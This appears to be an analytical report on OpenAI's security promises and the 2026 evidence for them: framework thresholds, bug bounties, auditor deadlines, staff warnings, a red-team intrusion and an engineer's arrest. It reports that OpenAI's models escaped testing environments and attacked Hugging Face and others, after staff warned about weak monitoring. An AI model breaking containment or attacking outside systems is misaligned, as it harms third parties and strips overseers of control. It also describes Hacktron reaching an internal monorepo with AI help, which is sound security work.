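The framework sets two capability thresholds. Before deploying a model with "High" capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks and have security controls suited to that level. These include limiting each person's access to what they need and having outside auditors check the controls regularly. For a model with "Critical" capability, OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. It hadn't yet worked out what security controls that level would need, and it promised to halt development of such a model until it had. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends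 safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and the board committee oversees the decisions.

This is a better promise than "invest in security", because a specific event triggers it. But OpenAI judges both whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the controls are good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company said its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it was rewriting the framework. Astra came out within weeks. A rewrite was justified, since the old version left the Critical controls undefined, but OpenAI was changing the rules just as a model might have triggered the strictest of them.

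The best evidence that OpenAI acted on the segmentation recommendation is a July 2025 Financial Times report that the company had greatly tightened internal access. According to the report, which cited people close to OpenAI, only staff cleared for a sensitive project could discuss it, even in shared offices. Some rooms required a fingerprint scan, and systems holding important technology couldn't connect to the internet without explicit approval. These measures would have made the 2023 theft harder if OpenAI applied them widely. Staff accounts from 2026 suggest that gaps remained.

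OpenAI also promised foreign governments interested in hosting its data centres that nobody would get access to its sensitive technology without the company's direct approval.

### Paying and inviting outsiders to attack

OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023 with a top payment of $20,000. In March 2025 it raised the maximum to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings, as part of a wider expansion of its security programme.

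In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000, including bonuses. The top base payment stayed at $100,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The increases in smaller payments were more important for most researchers. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also added bonuses for well-documented reports and regular contributors, and topped up payments from the previous 30 days.

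Outsiders can check a bug bounty better than almost any of OpenAI's other promises, because the rates are public and researchers who don't get paid tend to complain. But bounties mostly find flaws that people can reach from outside, and they do little about an employee who misuses legitimate access.

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI also announced its next "security sprint", in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to attack its defences alongside the company's own teams. In the joint announcement, Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI for setting "an important example", but as a business partner he is not an independent judge. Four days later OpenAI announced separate work with another firm, Hacktron, to test its connections to other companies' services, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*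 (2026) reported. Inviting outside attackers is good practice, but outsiders can't judge the results without knowing what the testers found and how quickly OpenAI fixed it.

### New governance promises and the auditor deadline

The law now requires OpenAI to keep some of its security promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets Californian and European requirements, including the EU's cybersecurity rules for models. California's law requires large AI developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, but a regulator can at least ask for evidence of compliance.

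After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI's promises shifted towards containing its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes keeping frontier training off the live internet, reviewing models before they move from research to staff use and then to release, and stopping a model quickly if something goes wrong. It also sets out how OpenAI will respond to incidents and disclose them. Because OpenAI stayed silent about the 2023 breach, the next serious incident will be a good test of its promise to disclose.

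Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced its first "embedded" assessors, outside organisations that work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will study model alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the public may learn more from their work about OpenAI's models than about who can read the company's research files.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, which is OpenAI's nearest deadline. Standards for internal controls and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026, *White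 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no penalty for missing the December deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

Even if OpenAI meets the deadline, the auditor's job will be to monitor the safety of its models, which does not necessarily include checking whether an intruder or employee could steal them.

### The commitments and the evidence so far

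Every entry dated June 2024 or earlier predates the public report of the breach.

| Date | Promise | Test of fulfilment | Public evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Pay outsiders who report security flaws | Published rates and actual payments | Programme still running, at higher rates |
| July 2023 | Protect unreleased weights and detect insider threats | Outside review of who has access | OpenAI's own progress reports |
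| 3 May 2024 | Six measures for secure AI infrastructure | Working versions in the data centres that OpenAI uses | OpenAI described some related controls in June 2024 |
| 21 May 2024 | Need-to-know access to algorithmic secrets | Audit of staff access | OpenAI's statement; 2025 press report of tighter access |
| June 2024 | Several approvals for access to weights; limits on outgoing traffic | Published results of outside testing | OpenAI says a consultancy tested the environment |
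| September 2024 | More internal segmentation and round-the-clock staff | Audit of access; staffing figures | Press report supports segmentation; OpenAI gave no staffing target |
| September 2024 | Evaluate an industry group for sharing threats | A working group with OpenAI as a member | US government was still calling for one in July 2025 |
| March 2025 | Top bounty of $100,000 | Published rates and actual payments | Same top base rate in November 2026 |
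| April 2025 | Security controls that match a model's capability | Outside audit against the framework | OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 |
| October 2025 | Stronger board committee; second director off the company's board within a year | Board lists; a record of the committee's decisions | Christiano's appointment met the deadline |
| November 2025 | Client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages | Researchers inspect the released feature | Stuckey said details would follow |
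| May 2026 | Follow a framework tied to Californian and EU rules | Checks by regulators | OpenAI published the framework |
| November 2026 | Base bounties up to $30,000 in core products; $172,000 maximum with bonuses | Published rates and actual payments | New rates in force, including for pending reports |
| November 2026 | Security sprint with Cathedral | Published findings and fixes | OpenAI announced the partnership |
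| November 2026 | Contain models in training; disclose incidents | Prompt disclosure of the next serious incident | OpenAI published its procedures |
| By 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor for model safety | OpenAI names the auditor and the scope of the work | Deadline not yet reached in early December |

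## What staff, outside researchers and prosecutors said in 2026

Most of the evidence that OpenAI has kept its security promises comes from OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026, other people began describing its security in public. Much of what they described was unflattering, though each of them saw only part of the company.

### Staff warnings about testing and internal access

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them on 29 September 2026. Business Standard reprinted the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

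Messages written at the time are stronger evidence than later recollections. The employees also said that OpenAI added no new security protocols afterwards, but that claim rests on their word, and they might not have heard about changes elsewhere in the company. The headline isn't quite right, because the executives did answer. That is arguably worse for them, since it means they knew about the risk and put the release date first.

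In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The emails could be important to that claim, because they suggest that people inside the company had already noticed this kind of weakness. They don't show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, since staff who see a model misbehaving must still be able to stop it in time.

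Reuters reported in early November, citing five people familiar with the matter, that employees had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and so before the 2023 breach. They took these concerns to top executives and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. If the five people are right, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo was one of several complaints.

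Their most specific criticism concerned OpenAI's monorepo, a single store holding most of the company's code. Anyone who could get into it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Its dense, complicated contents may once have put thieves off, but AI agents can now search that much material for them. The five also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-storage service, and on Slack, a workplace messaging service. That documentation sounds similar to the material the hacker took from the employee forum in 2023.

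OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all its code, critical details of its models or the model weights, according to AsiaOne. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts could be right. The sources were describing where most of the code was, and partly how things used to be, while OpenAI was describing what it now keeps elsewhere. They could still disagree about how much a thief would learn from the rest. OpenAI's answer is clearer about the weights than about research methods, because the company decides which details count as "critical".

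For the same reason, it is unclear whether OpenAI kept its 2024 promise of need-to-know access to its algorithmic secrets. If those secrets were always in the separate stores, the monorepo didn't break the promise. But the monorepo showed engineers the details of unrelated projects, which is hard to reconcile with the broader segmentation OpenAI said it was pursuing in September 2024.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, gave a reason such warnings might go unheeded. He wrote on X that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from the country's greatest adversaries. On this view, replacing the executives wouldn't help much, because their successors would face the same rivals. Extra security layers can also slow research, and Reuters noted that they might complicate the very large stock-market listings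 that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning.

DePue had worked at the company, but his claim about what its leaders want is an inference, and he applied it to the whole industry. The executives' reply to the two employees fits his claim well. The best evidence against the strong version of the claim is Thibault Sottiaux's reported decision to reassign engineers to security, which must have slowed the company somewhat. But that decision came after the Hugging Face attack, so it may show only that leaders will accept delays once a failure has become public, which is much less reassuring.

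OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said OpenAI was one of the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and foreign states. In the remarks Reuters printed, she did not directly address the claim that management had failed to act on the warnings.

### Outside researchers who got in

Independent security researchers told the Times that they had recently found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have let them see the company's internal code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. They said OpenAI initially disregarded them when they contacted it.

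Researchers like these can usually prove that a flaw is real, while an anonymous former employee can't prove a general complaint about lax controls. But the researchers know much less about whether anyone else found the flaw first, or how well the company's other defences work.

The best-documented case involves Hacktron, a small security company. Plumb (2026) reported in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's internal monorepo in less than 72 hours with help from Anthropic's Claude models, compromising employees' ChatGPT accounts along the way. They then opened one harmless pull request, a proposal to change code, and stopped without reading the source code.

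This supports part of what the staff told Reuters. It shows that a monorepo was still in use in 2026 and that an outsider who took over the right employee's account could reach it. It doesn't show how much valuable material was inside, because the researchers chose not to look. Proposing a change also doesn't mean that Hacktron could have added it to OpenAI's products. Plumb argued that companies should distinguish between what an account can read, what it can change and what it can merge into the main code.

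AI coding agents make those distinctions more important. A monorepo makes it easier for both engineers and agents to work across a company's code, but it doesn't isolate projects as separate repositories would. An agent may also have broad access that stays switched on. Hacktron wrote that it could in theory have reached GitHub, Slack and email, because people connect those services to ChatGPT and Codex. An employee might have reasonable permissions in each service and still create a serious problem by connecting them all to one account.

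Hacktron may have been among the researchers who spoke to the Times, since the findings overlap, but the complaint about OpenAI's slow response may have come from someone else. There is little detail on OpenAI's side of that dispute. According to an AI-generated summary on The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues. That is difficult to reconcile with the complaint that reports were disregarded at first, unless OpenAI counts from when it accepted that a report was genuine.

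This could have a fairly innocent explanation. Matt Knight described in 2024 how OpenAI used its own models to filter bug bounty submissions. If a filter wrongly rejects a serious report, the researcher who sent it will feel ignored, even though nobody decided to ignore it. I don't know whether that happened here. It would still be a security failure, because outside reports are of little use if the company misses the important ones.

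OpenAI later raised its bounties and partnered with Hacktron, which suggests that it came to take such work seriously, whatever happened to the earlier reports. But Hacktron now has a business relationship with the company it embarrassed, so its future comments will be less independent.

### The recorder in the executive conference room

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

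The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he was not authorised to enter it or attend meetings there. Executives often used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

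Prosecutors also allege that he used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). They say he entered the conference room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. OpenAI had known about the recorder for several days by then. Later that day, or perhaps earlier, its security staff found his unattended bag in another room, with his identification and a second, similar recorder inside.

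OpenAI said it reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed the employee, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. The company had not reported its 2023 breach to the FBI.

Officials immediately described the arrest as a matter of national security, but Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) pointed out that the complaint doesn't allege spying. In a later filing, prosecutors wrote that recording the meetings would be criminal whether Alfozan wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both. They also said that more serious charges might follow.

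The possible Saudi connection mattered most in the argument over bail. On 19 October the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, ordered Alfozan held because of a "significant" risk that he wouldn't return to court. Prosecutors said he had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself and his family, leaving on 12 October. He was arrested three days before that date, and his wife and baby son left without him. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had paid for their tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them when the flight was cancelled. Alfozan's lawyers replied that this man was a relative by marriage and that his wife had left because of a visa problem, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

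Tse was also troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to cover bail of any amount. But on 24 November he agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and orders to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The bail ruling doesn't clear Alfozan of the charge he actually faces.

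The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished and that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many with discussions of what "may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). These accounts could both be accurate, because the recordings might contain trade secrets without proving that he meant to steal them or give them to anyone. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (2026).

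### Whether the discovery shows OpenAI's security working

Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI's recent actions "show that programme doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively". The obvious example is the discovery of the recorder, but former employees drew the opposite conclusion from it and told Reuters that they weren't surprised.

OpenAI has a reasonable case. No large company can avoid ever hiring someone who would misuse their access, so it also needs to catch such people quickly. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI found this recorder within about two days, worked out when it had been installed and had camera footage to help identify a suspect. It then went to the FBI in time for agents to arrest him before his flight. This is also one of the few times outsiders have seen any of the company's promised insider-threat safeguards in use.

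The audio files are the main problem for this argument. If prosecutors are right about them, someone was recording conversations at OpenAI for weeks before anybody noticed. The files may not come from the executive conference room, and some may be recordings of meetings that Alfozan was entitled to attend, but finding one device after two days would still be a partial success at best.

In its summary, the Justice Department says only that OpenAI personnel discovered the recorder, not how they found it. That matters because a routine search for hidden devices would probably find another one, while a chance look behind the television might not be repeated.

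The concerns that critics described to Reuters were mostly about access to code and documents, and even excellent controls on those wouldn't stop an employee from hiding a microphone in a meeting room. A less publicised allegation supports the critics better. Prosecutors said in a court filing that Alfozan had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He worked on the product team, so it is hard to see why he would have needed this. If the allegation is true, the tool gave him the kind of easy access to information unrelated to his job that staff had been complaining about for years.

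From the available evidence, OpenAI seems to have responded to the recorder better than it limited what an employee could find out beforehand. The trial may make this clearer, because the people who found the recorder would be obvious witnesses.
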